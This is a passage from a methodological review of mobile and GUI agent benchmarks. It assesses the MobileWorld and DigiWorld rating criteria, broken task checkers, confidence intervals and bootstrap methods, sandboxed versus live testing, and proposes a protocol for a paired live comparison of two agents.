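| Sandboxed execution | No outside dependencies, and an exact reset | Full | Full |
| Multifactorial variability | At least two things, such as data and appearance, vary independently | Partial | None |

The partial ratings for integrity seem right. Favreau and colleagues found an AndroidWorld task that tells agents to copy expenses whose notes end in "Reimbursable", but its checker expects the notes without that word. Their early system failed the task in all 24 runs. D'Oro and colleagues themselves found eight MobileWorld shopping tasks that failed in every run because of a broken signal from the app.

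Two other ratings are generous. D'Oro and colleagues call MobileWorld fully sandboxed, but they had to leave out 40 tasks because those tasks needed outside online services, and some of the remaining tasks needed live internet access. They also give their own benchmark, DigiWorld, full marks for realism, although its 15 apps are purpose-built and their rubric gives such apps only partial marks unless they closely copy real products.

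The variability criterion comes from the replay-script experiment described earlier. On OSWorld, a desktop benchmark, the script scored 71.1% and the model it copied scored 70.6%. If a task always starts and responds the same way, a script built from k attempts provably has an expected score equal to the model's pass@k, because it has a successful route to replay whenever at least one attempt succeeded. The paper reporting the experiment also objects to pass@k because an agent's failed attempts have consequences. Unlike bad drafts of a program, which a programmer can throw away, messages sent to the wrong person can't be taken back.

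Their statistical advice starts with small samples. The ordinary interval, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), has no width at all when an agent succeeds on every attempt. With three attempts per configuration, it contained the true success rate only 25% of the time in their simulation. They recommend the Wilson interval, which has the limits

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. Its coverage stayed near 95%. Three successes in three attempts give an interval from 44% to 100%, and 116 in 116 give one from 96.8% to 100%.

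For a whole benchmark, they recommend a hierarchical bootstrap. A bootstrap repeatedly resamples the existing results, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and measures how much the average changes. The hierarchical version resamples the task templates within each app, then the configurations of each template, then the attempts. In another simulation, resampling only the attempts gave intervals that contained the true score 17% of the time. Also resampling the configurations raised this to 56%, and including the task templates raised it to 95%. The choice of tasks again accounted for the largest part of the uncertainty that simpler methods miss.

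They then ran each of three models 20 times on each of DigiWorld's 387 task templates, for 7,740 runs per model. Even so, the intervals for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro overlapped broadly, while GPT-5.4 was clearly behind. Changing only the visual theme moved Claude's success rate by an average of 16 points, up or down, but much of that movement could come from the agent's randomness. The paper's separate estimate of the true variation between configurations is only about 5 points.

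D'Oro and colleagues treat the apps as a fixed list, so the method never redraws them. The intervals therefore apply only to performance on those 15 apps. For a live benchmark meant to represent everyday phone use, testers should also check how much the result changes when they leave out one app at a time.

### Sandboxes or live tests

D'Oro and colleagues argue that live results drift with updates, A/B tests and network faults, so nobody can reproduce them. A live benchmark therefore can't meet all of their criteria. They credit the two live benchmarks WebVoyager and DigiData-Bench only for realism.

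The *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* argues the opposite, that sandboxes leave out the expired logins, CAPTCHAs and fraud checks that decide whether an agent is usable. But Xiaomi still uses sandboxes for experiments that need the same starting page, cache and account every time. This division is sensible because a developer needs fixed conditions to tell whether a change improved an agent, and a sandbox provides them more easily. The developer still has to test under the conditions customers face to estimate how often the agent will succeed for them.

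D'Oro and colleagues defend DigiWorld's cost by arguing that many runs on one fixed configuration measure performance precisely for that configuration, when what matters is performance across realistic conditions. This argument also supports live testing, because a sandbox that never shows a login page has the same limitation. They correctly object that live scores can't be reproduced exactly, but the difference between two agents tested side by side can be much more stable than either score. The re-runs in *AndroidFlux* also show that a resettable environment doesn't guarantee a reproducible score unless testers publish the set-up in detail.

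### A protocol for a live comparison

Suppose a team wants to know which of two agents is better on live apps. The smallest difference it can expect to detect four times out of five, at the usual 5% threshold, is about

2.8√((B + W/k)/n)

Here B measures how much the agents' true difference varies from task to task, and W is the random variation of the two agents added together. The early system from Favreau and colleagues implies a W of about 0.15 for two such agents. If the agents disagree on a quarter of the tasks in a single attempt, B is about 0.10. With 300 tasks, one attempt each would detect a difference of 8 points, and three attempts each would detect 6. Running 900 different tasks once would detect 5, but someone has to write and check them. The team could settle on 300 tasks and three attempts:

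1. **Tasks.** Draw 300 tasks at random from real requests, in fixed proportions by app and length. Before each round, have a person confirm that every task is still possible. Fix the success rules, step limit and permitted tools before the first run.
2. **Repeats.** Run three rounds a week apart, with one attempt per agent at each task. This gives 1,800 runs. At 20 minutes each, 20 phones need 10 hours per round.
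3. **Ordering.** Start both agents on the same task within a few minutes of each other, on two phones with matched accounts. Choose at random which agent gets which phone, and shuffle the tasks in each round. A team with one phone can alternate the agents, reset the account between them and choose at random which goes first.
4. **Faults.** Leave pop-ups and slow pages in the test. If a dead phone or a service outage makes a task impossible for either agent, repeat the attempt for both, at most twice. Someone who doesn't know which agent was affected should make that decision. If the fault persists, drop the pair from the main result, but also publish a success rate that counts environment errors as failures. Never repeat a run just because an agent failed.
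5. **Publication.** Release every run with its task, agent and model version, phone, app version, time, number of steps and verdict. Report each agent's average and pass^3, and the paired difference with an interval from a bootstrap that redraws whole tasks, keeping all six attempts at a task together.

If the first agent averages 78% and the second 72%, the difference is 6 points, with an interval from about 1.6 to 10.4. The team should also report each round separately, because three rounds are too few to represent a year of app changes. If the first agent led by 9, 8 and 1 points, the average would still be 6, but the team would have reason to check the recorded app versions to see whether an app was updated before the third round.
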